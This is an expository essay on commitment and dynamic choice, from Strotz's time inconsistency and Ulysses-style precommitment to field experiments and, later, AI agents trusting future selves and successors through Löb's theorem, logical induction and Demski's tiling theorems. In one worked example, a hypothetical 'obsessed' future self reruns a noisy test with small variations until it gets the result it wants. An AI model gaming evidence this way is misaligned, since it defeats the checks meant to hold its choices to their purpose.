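A naive Ulysses picks the plan he likes best now and assumes he will stick to it. He leaves his ears open and his hands free, expects a payoff of 10 and gets 0. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what he will do and picks the best plan he will actually carry out. If he has no rope, he uses the wax and gets 6. If he has a rope, he ties himself to the mast and gets 9, because the discomfort reduces his payoff by 1. A resolute Ulysses leaves his hands free, hears the song, steers for home because he had decided to, and gets 10.

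Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed how such conflicts can arise without any Sirens. His planner divides a fixed stock of consumption over the period from 0 to $T$. At time $\tau$, the value of a consumption plan $C$ is

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction at date $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. Suppose the weights are 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after. In 1956 the planner compares a satisfaction of 10 in 1957 with one of 15 in 1958. They are worth 5 and 6, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When 1957 arrives, they are worth 10 and 7.5, and she takes the smaller one. She has learned nothing in between and her tastes haven't changed in any way she couldn't have predicted. Strotz proved that plans are safe from such reversals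 only if the weights fall by the same proportion each year, so that $\lambda(t) = k^t$. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, she would prefer to wait in both years.

Strotz calls a person who doesn't notice the conflict a spendthrift. Someone who does notice it can "precommit" by removing later options or attaching penalties to them, or she can settle for the best plan that her later selves will follow. Strotz had his own university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used. But foresight doesn't always change behaviour. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that if utility is logarithmic, naive savers, who don't notice the conflict, save exactly as much as sophisticated savers, who do.

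The economist Peter Hammond applied the distinction in the 1970s to a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who will want to continue if she tries it. A naive chooser tries the drug and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one never starts. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a person who could try the drug and then stop as planned would do better by her original standards than either of them, without needing ropes or locks to restrain her. He called this resolute choice. (Christopher Meacham has proposed a related rule, on which an agent acts as it would earlier have bound itself to act.) It is hard to explain why the later self, which wants something else, should follow the plan.

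### Whether resolve can hold a later self

*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) retells the story of Ulysses in a modern setting. Walking home from the office, Ulysses would rather have dinner with Penelope than drink at a bar called the Sirens, but he knows that his preference will reverse once his friends call out to him. The political theorist Jon Elster thinks that Ulysses should take a different street. For Elster, an agent binds itself if it acts now to remove some of its later options without adding any, and if this is easier than resisting later would be. Deciding to walk past the bar doesn't bind Ulysses, because it removes no options. Elster also holds that to prefer the bar just is to choose it when it is available, so Ulysses can't both prefer the bar and walk past it.

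Elster's definition is narrower than the ordinary notion of binding. A saver who faces a penalty for early withdrawal can still withdraw, so the account meets the definition only if withdrawing without a penalty counts as an option the saver has lost.

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision removes an option, because once Ulysses has settled the matter he no longer has a choice to make. Verbeek replies that this would make deciding a cure for weakness of will. It would also mean that nobody ever breaks a genuine decision, but people plainly do.

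On Verbeek's own account, the decision gives Ulysses a reason to follow it. Ulysses expects to think, as he passes the bar, that going in is better. But he also expects to think it in a hurry, with his friends shouting, so he has grounds to trust his present judgement more. Verbeek borrows the philosopher Govert den Hartogh's comparison of an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows them without working out the case for herself, as long as she believes the doctor was better placed to judge. Some expected changes of preference don't call for such deference. Verbeek imagines Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and expects to feel differently at sixteen. Mark has no reason to think his older self will judge badly, so he shouldn't decide anything now.

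Some philosophers object that people cannot create reasons merely by making decisions. If Ulysses had no sufficient reason to go home before he decided to, it is hard to see how deciding gave him one. On John Broome's view, the decision creates neither a reason nor a new requirement. Rationality already required Ulysses, like everyone else, to carry out any decision he made or give it up. Verbeek thinks this leaves Ulysses too free to change his mind, and he offers a case in which a decision seems to create a reason. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin, with heads for Peter and tails for Jane. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, but only because she decided that tails would mean Jane. The example is persuasive, but because the mother had no preference between the children, it doesn't show that a decision can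 outweigh a strong preference for something else.

In *Agency and time*, Ferrero (2022) describes a doubt raised by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou. She considers a model in which a person is a series of momentary selves that may not identify with one another. If rationality takes each self's values as given, it is unclear why today's self should put yesterday's values first.

People are clearly capable of resolve some of the time. Benhabib and Bisin (2005), in *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, model a consumer who overspends when she lets automatic processes run but can keep to her savings goal through effortful control. She uses control only when the loss from giving in to temptation would exceed a certain amount. They argue that much of this structure fits what neuroscientists know about control in the brain, and they criticize standard behavioural economics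 for leaving it out. In a laboratory experiment, Hey asked people to divide a sum of money in two successive decisions, with a chance event in between. Most of them chose resolutely, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or looked only one step ahead. But sticking to a plan for dividing money in a laboratory is much easier than resisting a powerful temptation.

The comparison with a doctor's orders is the most useful part of this debate for an agent that is still working out its values. An earlier self may judge better because it is further from the temptation. Strotz would trust someone to decide today how to divide spending and saving over the rest of his life, provided that the plan started a couple of years from now. But a later self may judge better if it has finished the calculation. If the agent with program C decides on project A today, a future self that is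 tired and confused should respect the decision, but one that has run C and seen it output 1 need not. Resolve also works only if the future self will follow the decision. If it will pursue project B regardless, the agent needs an external constraint.

### Plans as settled subgoals

Sometimes an agent should fix its later choices even if it expects no temptation, because it can't think about everything at once. This is central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017) says that people make partial plans, which settle some practical questions in advance. A plan then raises questions about means and rules out some of the answers. Verbeek gives the example of deciding to attend a conference, which raises the question of how to get there and rules out a faculty meeting at the same time, but leaves open what to wear. The traveller treats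 attending the conference as a settled subgoal while she works out the rest.

Settled subgoals save deliberation only if people don't keep reopening them. But a plan that nobody could reopen would be dangerous, since people make plans with incomplete knowledge. Under Verbeek's rule, a person reopens a plan only if she learns something that would have changed her original decision. Even then, she may do better to keep to the plan if she has to choose in a hurry and is likely to make a mistake.

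Philosophers disagree about how strongly a person should resist reconsidering a plan. According to Ferrero, Richard Holton thinks resolutions are meant to prevent the reconsideration that temptation would prompt. Bratman allows a tempted person to reconsider, as long as she recognizes that her current preference is temporary and doesn't represent her standpoint over time. He calls his position a modest conservatism about plans.

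Much of this comes down to costs and benefits. Suppose that reconsidering takes effort worth $d$, and has a probability $p$ of leading the agent to an improvement worth $g$. It also has a probability $m$ of leading to a mistake that costs $l$. Then the agent should reopen the plan only if

$$pg > d + ml.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $g = 4$ and $d = 0.2$, a calm agent that never makes mistakes should think again, because $pg = 0.4$ is more than $d$. If friends are shouting and there is also a 0.1 chance of a mistake that loses 6, the expected loss from reconsidering rises to $0.2 + 0.1 \times 6 = 0.8$. This is more than 0.4, so the agent should carry on as planned. The agent can't compute these quantities exactly each time without doing the thinking it wanted to avoid, so in practice it needs a simple test such as Verbeek's.

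That test needs an amendment if the agent is logically uncertain. When C finishes running, the agent hasn't observed anything new about the world outside its own calculations, so a rule that required outside evidence would keep it on project A even after C had output 1. The test must therefore count a finished calculation as something new, but not a return of the same doubts.

Agents may also discover that they framed the decision badly. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes an agency that plans to deepen a village well. It works out the cost of drilling and how more water would affect local prices. Then somebody notices that the well might lower the water table under the neighbouring villages, and the agency has to decide whether to pay for a survey. Hammond proposes that, after each decision in such cases,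 the agent should discard the possibilities it has ruled out, use the time saved to add detail to those that remain, and then make only the next decision.

An agent that follows this cycle without foresight will lurch from one model to the next. To do better, it has to value future positions that it can't analyse fully, as a chess player judges a position without playing out the rest of the game. Hammond recommends estimating how valuable each position will prove in hindsight. The estimate should account for how many useful options a position leaves open.

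### What flexibility and temptation are worth

Strotz thought that the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep options open. The economist David Kreps gave this idea an exact form in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considered an agent that chooses a menu now and an item from it later. The value of menu $X$ is

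$$V(X) = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x \in X} u(x,s),$$

where each $s$ is a possible state of the agent's later tastes. A diner booking a table may prefer steak to chicken at the moment but still choose a restaurant that serves both, because by Saturday she may want chicken. Kreps showed that an agent's choices among menus fit this formula if they meet two conditions. Adding items never makes a menu worse. And if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu brings none either.

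The states can stand for the outputs of program C, since they don't have to be events that anyone else could observe. A menu with both projects tomorrow is worth 9, the value of waiting, and a menu with only project A is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so the flexibility is worth 3.6. The problem of scale also reappears, because doubling $u$ in one state and halving that state's probability doesn't change the value of any menu. Choices among menus therefore don't reveal the probabilities and the units separately.

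An agent described by this formula would never give anything up to remove an option, because it expects its later self to choose well in every state. Good's theorem that free information can't hurt relies on a similar assumption. The theorem applies to agents that revise their beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes.

Temptation changes the calculation. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in work from 2001, proposed that the value of a menu $X$ is

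$$W(X) = \max_{x \in X}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in X} v(y).$$

Here $u$ measures how good the agent calmly judges an option to be, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. Suppose that for Verbeek's Ulysses, going home has a $u$ of 10 and a $v$ of 0, and the bar has a $u$ of 4 and a $v$ of 5. If he takes the other street, his only option is to go home, which is worth 10. If he passes the bar, he compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 5 and still goes home, but the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, because resisting the bar lowers its value by 5. If the bar had a $v$ of 8, he would compare 10 with 12 and go in, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4.

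A sophisticated agent of the kind Strotz described takes the other street only if it expects to give in. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent may also take it to avoid the strain of resisting. Its ranking of menus is consistent, so it doesn't disagree with itself over time. Gul and Pesendorfer later extend the model to an infinite series of decisions and use it to account for experiments in which people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, but prefer the larger one when both are delayed.

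An agent that is unsure of its values may want flexibility and fear temptation in the same decision. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos model both in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). In their model, a consumer will divide her income between spending $c$ and savings $k$. How much she needs to spend depends on $\theta$, which only she will observe, and only when she makes the choice. Her present self wants to maximize $\theta u(c) + w(k)$, but her later self will maximize $\theta u(c) + \beta w(k)$, with $\beta$ less than 1. The later self will know $\theta$ but, in the present self's view, will care too little about saving.

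Suppose her income is 100, $u$ and $w$ are logarithms, $\beta$ is 0.8, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3. This gives the following amounts of spending:

| | Low need ($\theta = 1$) | High need ($\theta = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| What the present self wants | 50 | 75 |
| What a free later self spends | 55.6 | 78.9 |
| With a limit of 75 | 55.6 | 75 |
| The best fixed amount | 66.7 | 66.7 |

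By the present self's standards, the limit of 75 is better than complete freedom, which is better than a fixed amount. Allowing only withdrawals of exactly 50 or 75 would be better still, since her later self would pick the right one in each case, but this works only because there are two levels of need. Amador and colleagues show that when need can vary continuously and its distribution meets certain conditions, the best rule is to require a minimum level of saving and let the later self, who knows her need, choose freely above it.

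### How reliable the future self has to be

The agent with program C can't observe how its future self will behave, but it can estimate a probability $r$ that this self will run C and follow the output. With probability $1 - r$, the future self will do project B regardless. Suppose that which of these happens has nothing to do with what C outputs. A reliable future self is worth 9. An unreliable one is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, because B is the right project 40 percent of the time. If the agent waits and leaves its future self free, its expected utility is

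$$9r + 3.6(1-r) = 3.6 + 5.4r.$$

Starting project A today is worth 6, so waiting is better only if $r$ exceeds 4/9, or about 44 percent. The future self doesn't have to be very reliable, because what it may learn is valuable and even its fixed idea is sometimes right. At $r = 0.5$, waiting is worth 6.3.

The threshold depends on what the unreliable self would do:

| An unreliable future self will | Value of waiting | Waiting beats project A now if |
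|---|---|---|
| do project A regardless | 5.4 + 3.6$r$ | $r > 1/6$ |
| do project B regardless | 3.6 + 5.4$r$ | $r > 4/9$ |
| do neither project | 9$r$ | $r > 2/3$ |

A future self that stubbornly does A causes little harm, since the agent would have bound it to A anyway. One too distracted to do either project causes the most harm. An agent therefore needs some idea of how often its future self might go wrong and in what ways.

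### A subgoal with a way out

Besides binding its future self completely or leaving it free, the agent can fix a subgoal and state in advance what would cancel it. Suppose the agent starts project A today and makes a contract to finish it. Its future self can escape the contract only by producing a proof, checked by a third party, that C outputs 1. If the future self abandons A partway through and does B instead, B is worth 7 under $U_B$ because of the lost time.

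If C outputs 0, no valid proof that it outputs 1 exists, so the future self has to finish A, which is worth 10. If C outputs 1, the future self finds the proof and switches, which is worth 7. The plan has an expected utility of

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 7 = 8.8.$$

This is true whatever $r$ is, because a future self that follows C and one that is obsessed with B behave the same way under the contract. When C outputs 1, both want to switch and will look for the proof. When it outputs 0, the obsessed self would like to switch but can't. Waiting with no contract is better only if 3.6 + 5.4$r$ > 8.8, which means $r$ must exceed 26/27, or about 96 percent. For an agent with a perfectly reliable future self, the contract is worse than waiting without one by only 0.2, but at $r = 0.5$ it is better by 2.5.

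The escape clause also keeps the subgoal connected to its purpose. Project A serves the agent's values only if C outputs 0, and the clause releases the future self if it can show that C does not output 0. Demski and Garrabrant's money-making helper had no such clause.

The agent could put the same clause in a contract for tomorrow that requires its future self to do A unless it has a proof that C outputs 1. If such a proof is certain to be ready by then, the contract is worth 9, slightly more than starting today, but the proof may not be ready.

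A complete record of C's run proves what it outputs, but checking every step could take as long as running C again. Some outputs have much shorter proofs. Suppose C searches for a school timetable without clashes and outputs 1 if it finds one. The timetable is then the proof, and anyone can check it in minutes. If C outputs 0 because no such timetable exists, repeating the search may be about the fastest way to show this.

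Let $q$ be the probability that if C outputs 1, the future self can produce a checkable proof in time. Then:

- Starting A today with the escape clause is worth 6 + 2.8$q$.
- Waiting until tomorrow under the same clause is worth 5.4 + 3.6$q$.
- Waiting with no contract is still worth 3.6 + 5.4$r$.

Starting today is the better of the two contracts unless $q$ is more than 3/4. If $q$ is 1/2, that contract is worth 7.4, and leaving the future self free is better only if $r$ is more than about 70 percent. If there is no hope of a short proof, the escape clause is useless, so the agent is bound to project A, which is worth 6, and the threshold for $r$ falls back to 4/9. An agent whose values are hard to verify therefore has more reason to trust its future self, because it has no good way to supervise that self.

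Suppose instead that only an output of 0 has a short proof. The agent could reverse the contract, so that the future self must do B unless it proves that C outputs 0. If switching from B to A is also worth 7, this would yield 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 with a reliable future self. But a future self obsessed with B will never look for the proof that would stop it, so the reversed contract is worth only 4 + 4.2$r$. Requiring proof works best when the self that the agent is worried about has to supply it.

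The agent might also accept weaker evidence, such as the quick test that predicts C's output correctly 80 percent of the time. If the future self runs the test once and switches to B when it predicts a 1, the plan is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 7 = 7.04, which is better than having no way out. However, an obsessed future self may be able to rerun the test with small variations until it gets the result it wants. It would then always switch, which is worth only 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The whole plan would be worth 2.8 + 4.24$r$, so the agent would do better to finish A without exception unless $r$ were above about 75 percent. The agent can allow weaker evidence if somebody else runs the test.

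### Commitment in the field

People deciding whether to bind themselves also have to guess how reliable they will be. Economists have tested how accurate these guesses are by offering people commitments and recording who accepts and what happens.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin report an experiment with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered a randomly chosen group an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. This comparison includes people who turned the account down, so the difference can't be due to keener savers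 choosing to open one. Women whose survey answers showed the kind of reversal that Strotz described were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if some of them knew they had this tendency. But higher savings don't prove that the customers were better off, since they may have given up something they needed.

In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income people in the Philippines an account that required regular deposits and let them choose the penalty for stopping. The offer increased bank savings four times as much as the offer of an account that only restricted withdrawals, but 55 percent of the customers who took the contract defaulted. John's evidence best supports the explanation that they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. People who seemed fully aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to take the contract, perhaps because they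 could see it was too weak for them.

A weak commitment can be worse than none. Suppose the agent with program C waits and promises to give up 1 unit of utility if its future self doesn't follow the program's output. If the penalty works, waiting is worth 9. If an obsessed future self does B anyway and takes the penalty, then at $r = 0.5$ waiting is worth 6.3 − 0.5 = 5.8. This makes waiting worse than starting project A today, whereas without the promise it was better.

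In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues used a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 participants to study whether the people who accept such contracts are the ones who need them. In a typical choice, a participant could have $80 for certain, or $80 only if she went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. She can't gain any money by choosing the conditional payment, so it makes sense mainly as a way to push herself. Many participants chose these contracts, and the contracts increased exercise. But the researchers also offered contracts that paid only if the participant went to the gym less often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted a contract to go less.

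Hardly anyone can need both, so many of these choices must have been close to guesses or reflected confusion about the offer. Carrera and colleagues found little connection between choosing a contract and how inconsistent people were, or believed themselves to be. Information that made participants more aware of their inconsistency reduced their demand for contracts. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that offering the contracts made participants worse off on average, and that a simple payment for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

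A gym contract rewards a fixed behaviour, so these results don't show how people would use a contract with a good escape clause. But they suggest that wanting to be bound is poor evidence of needing to be. To estimate $r$, a person would do better to count how many of her past plans she has carried out.

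## Relying on a future self that knows more

A record of past plans helps an agent judge a future self that will resemble its past selves. The record helps less if the future self will have finished calculations that no earlier self could do, or will be a successor that reasons much better than the agent that built it. The agent then has to decide how far to trust a future self whose choices it can't work out for itself.

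### Trust without prediction

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent can't check a successor that reasons better than it does by working out what the successor would do in every situation. An agent that could work out all the successor's choices could make them itself, so the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it would be for people to predict machines smarter than themselves. The agent with program C faces a small version of this problem. If it could predict which project tomorrow's self will pick, it would already know what C outputs and would have no reason to wait.

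It can still know that tomorrow's self will pick whichever project C favours, which was enough to show that waiting is worth 9. Similarly, a club player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can be confident of losing because she knows what the moves are meant to achieve and how well grandmasters choose them. Researchers call such general reasoning about a more capable agent Vingean reflection. *New report* (MIRI, 2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a paper on the subject, presents it as one part of keeping self-improving machines aligned with human interests.

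In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, engineers could use existing verification techniques to make sure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general running an entire war would be much harder, because it would have far more freedom to come up with strategies its makers hadn't thought of.

Standard decision theory can't represent the difference between knowing that a successor will choose rationally and knowing what it will choose. The theory assumes that agents are logically omniscient, and such an agent, if it knows its successor will choose rationally, also knows exactly what the successor will choose.

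### Reflection principles for beliefs and values

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule in 1984 for relating present beliefs to future ones, now known as the reflection principle. For any claim $A$,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r\big) = r.$$

If a person learns that tomorrow she will think rain 80 percent likely, she should think it 80 percent likely now. Van Fraassen defended this rule by showing how a bookmaker could profit from someone who breaks it. Suppose her probability for $A$, conditional on her giving it 0.9 tomorrow, is only 0.5. Today the bookmaker pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if $A$ is true. The sale is cancelled unless her probability tomorrow is 0.9. If it is, he sells the ticket back to her for 90 cents and keeps the 40-cent difference. If it isn't, he profits from a small side bet.

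The counterpart for values replaces the probability of a claim with the expected utility of an act $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[U(a) \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[U(a)] = v\big] = v.$$

Here $U$ is one function that both selves are trying to evaluate, such as the indexed function $U(o, c)$. Suppose today's self values project B at 3.6. On the supposition that tomorrow's self will estimate its value at 9, today's self should value it at 9 too.

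This principle explains why an agent should let a better-informed self choose. If it holds for all of tomorrow's estimates at once, and tomorrow's self will pick the act with the highest estimate, then Good's argument about free information applies. Leaving the choice to that self is then never worse, by today's standards, than picking tomorrow's act today.

The principle is stricter than Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, which only requires the average of the agent's later probabilities to match its present ones. Suppose tomorrow's self will decide what to believe about C's output by drawing a ball from an urn in which 60 percent of the balls are marked "0", and will then be certain of the result. The average probability that C outputs 0 stays at 0.6, so the process satisfies Armstrong's rule. But the draw has nothing to do with C, so project B is still worth only 3.6 even if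 tomorrow's self becomes certain that C outputs 1.

### When a later opinion deserves less weight

Reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability if the agent is sure that its later self will learn only truths, forget nothing and revise its beliefs correctly. Philosophers have found counterexamples by removing these conditions.

**Forgetting.** William Talbott imagined a person who knows that she is eating spaghetti tonight. In a year she won't remember, and will estimate the probability that she ate it tonight from how often she eats it, perhaps one in ten. That is no reason for her to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti. Similarly, an agent that has studied C's code and become 95 percent sure of the output shouldn't return to 60 percent because it expects to lose its notes overnight.

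**Manipulation.** In an example from David Christensen, a drug makes people certain that they can fly. Someone who supposes that she will take it and feel certain an hour from now should still think it almost impossible that she can fly. A bookmaker could win money from her by trading before and after the drug takes effect. The case therefore suggests that a sure loss of this kind need not mean her present beliefs are irrational.

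**Expected corruption of judgement.** A later self may simply reason badly because it is tired or has poor data. Suppose again that tomorrow's self will believe whatever the log says about C's output, and that the log is right 80 percent of the time. If the log says 1, the probability that C really outputs 1 is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73.$$

Tomorrow's self will value project B at 9, but today's self should value it at about 6.5 on that supposition. This is still more than project A would be worth, so following the log makes sense. If the log were right only 55 percent of the time, the same calculation would value project B at 0.45, and today's self would prefer project A even if tomorrow's self were certain that project B was better.

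In all these cases the later opinion is evidence, and the agent should weigh it according to how it was formed. This is harder when the later self will have finished a calculation, because it won't have revised its beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule, and the agent can't follow all of its reasoning. The agent then needs another reason to think the reasoning will be sound.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

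When the stakes are very high, as with autopilot software, engineers often want a formal proof. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent might want one too before it builds a smarter successor. The agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is also sound. A theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 blocks this argument.

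Let $T$ be a formal proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent acts only if it has a proof in $T$ that the act is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using $T$.

1. The agent knows that if the successor does $b$, there is a proof in $T$ that $b$ is safe.
2. To approve the successor without examining each act, the agent must prove, for every $b$, that if $T$ proves "$b$ is safe", then $b$ is safe.
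3. According to Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only if $T$ also proves $\varphi$ itself.
4. So $T$ could prove the statement in step 2 for every act only if it proved every act safe, including the disastrous ones. Its proofs of safety would then be worthless.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", and we add the denial of $\varphi$ to $T$ as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, which means that adding the denial of $\varphi$ to $T$ causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. The denial of $\varphi$ therefore contradicts $T$, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

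The agent can still approve a successor's act by proving directly that the act is safe, but the Vingean principle rules out such case-by-case checking. The difficulty is in certifying the system in general, so it arises even if $T$ is sound.

### Ways round the obstacle

The agent could give its successor a weaker proof system. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{10}$ can trust a successor that uses $T_9$. But that successor can only trust one that uses $T_8$, and after ten generations the agent's descendants can't approve any successors. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its predecessor, although the purpose of building successors was to reason better.

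An agent could avoid this decline by assuming its successors are sound, but then it may never do anything. The agent described earlier gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. If it trusts that tomorrow's self will act only in ways that guarantee a press on some day, today's self can safely leave the button alone. Tomorrow's self trusts the next day's self in the same way, and so on, so no self ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

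*Working through a small tiling result*, a post about a robot that deals with chocolate, takes a more modest approach. The robot can prove that whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof at that time that the successor is safe. It can't use a proof of fixed length to certify all future proofs of any length. The robot no longer has to prove that the conclusions of those proofs are true, so anyone who wants to conclude that the successors are safe has to trust the proof system on other grounds, as mathematicians do when they rely on arithmetic.

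Another option is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't have to prove that every act of its successor will be safe, as long as it expects the successor to choose well on average. But Soares and Fallenstein note that many of the same obstacles carry over to early attempts at combining logic and probability.

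### The self-trust theorem

Logical induction, the market in unproved statements, provides a form of probabilistic self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices have no predictable drift. Today's price for a statement will be close to today's expectation of its price on a given later day. Otherwise a trader could buy statements that were due to rise and sell them later at a profit. The same holds for the expected values of uncomputed numbers such as utilities.

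The self-trust theorem goes further. For a series of statements $\varphi_n$ that a fast program can list, and a threshold $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big] \;\gtrsim\; p\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, and $I_n$ is 1 if the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ will be clearly above $p$ and 0 if it won't be above $p$. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to an error that goes to zero as $n$ grows". Dividing both sides by $\mathbb{E}_n[I_n]$ gives a version of van Fraassen's principle: given that the later price will be above $p$, the present probability of $\varphi_n$ is at least about $p$.

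Between those two cases, $I_n$ has to rise gradually from 0 to 1, because a sharp threshold would lead to paradox. Consider the statement "the price of this statement on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is above 50 cents, the statement is false, so an agent that supposes this should give the statement a probability of 0 and disregard its later self. The market avoids the paradox by pricing such statements so close to 50 cents that nobody can tell in advance whether the price will be above or below it.

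The theorem avoids Löb's obstacle because the market never proves that its own reasoning is sound. It comes to trust its later prices the way it comes to trust any other pattern.

This trust partly extends to choices. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version that weights each later estimate by a continuous function of the later prices. Suppose tomorrow's self uses its prices to choose between two projects, and shifts smoothly from one to the other as their estimated values cross. Today's self can then expect that choice to be worth about what tomorrow's self will estimate.

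However, the result holds only in the long run, so it shares the main weakness of logical induction for an agent that has one day and one choice. It also covers only a market's trust in its own later prices, not a successor with a different design or a future self that ignores the prices. Choices raise a further difficulty that beliefs don't, because an agent that thinks project B would be a disaster will never try it, and so may never get the evidence that would correct its estimate.

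Demski has proposed studying when one reasoner should trust another, separate reasoner. One logical inductor would represent human progress in science and philosophy, and the other would represent progress by AI, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme.

### Demski's tiling theorems

In "Understanding Trust", Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to change itself. They divide an agent into moments that each make one decision. One moment trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it can. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to any modification that could remove those properties, so the properties repeat through time like tiles across a floor. The definition of trust also applies to two different agents, and *seeking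 collaborators*, a description of a research project on tiling, presents the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another.

A good property is unlikely to tile on its own. An agent that never lies might still build a successor that does, if its other aims favoured that. Demski and colleagues therefore try to show that a whole way of making decisions tiles. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in.

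One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, uses a single calculation to choose a policy, which specifies a response to every observation the agent might make. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that the result depends only on how the agent behaves. An environment that penalized agents for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act as the rewired robot would. In a fair environment, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

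This proof is short but unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything in advance and the agent never has to trust itself at another time. The assumption of fairness also excludes the cases Miller and colleagues describe, in which Alice treats a machine better because she can see that it hates breaking promises.

UDT 1.0, an earlier version, can fail to coordinate with itself because it chooses each response separately while unsure what the others will be. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and experimenters erase its memory of the first press but not of the rules. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5 and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks it chose red on the other occasion with probability $q$, red is worth $5q$ and green is worth $10(1-q)$. It will press red whenever $q$ is above two thirds, although pressing green both times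 would earn more. Such an agent would have reason to switch to UDT 1.1.

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 tiles if the environment is fair and such failures don't occur. But they aren't content with this result, because the agent's trust in itself comes straight from the assumption that its decisions are good. Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. It has five assumptions:

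- Each self-modification changes one response and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a response has the same value as pretending to force it and then making that response anyway.
- The agent is certain that its future self will follow the rule of UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts the rule will recommend.
- The agent is certain that its separate choices will fit together.
- The agent expects the choice its future self makes by maximizing to be at least as good as the best response it could name now.

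The proof compares forcing a particular response with leaving the choice open. Forcing a response can't be better than forcing the best one the agent can name. The last assumption implies that this response is no better than whatever maximizing will recommend, and the third and fourth imply that the future self will follow that recommendation if left alone. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For the agent with program C, forcing project A tomorrow is worth 5.4 and leaving the choice open is worth 9, even though the agent can't say which project its future self will choose.

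### What the theorems leave open

Demski and colleagues think their last assumption is too strong. The agent doesn't need to know its future act, but its estimate of how good that act will be must be as high as if it did. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she knows what it is. The agent must also be able to reason about its own expectations. An existing framework allows this without contradiction, but nobody could run it on a real computer.

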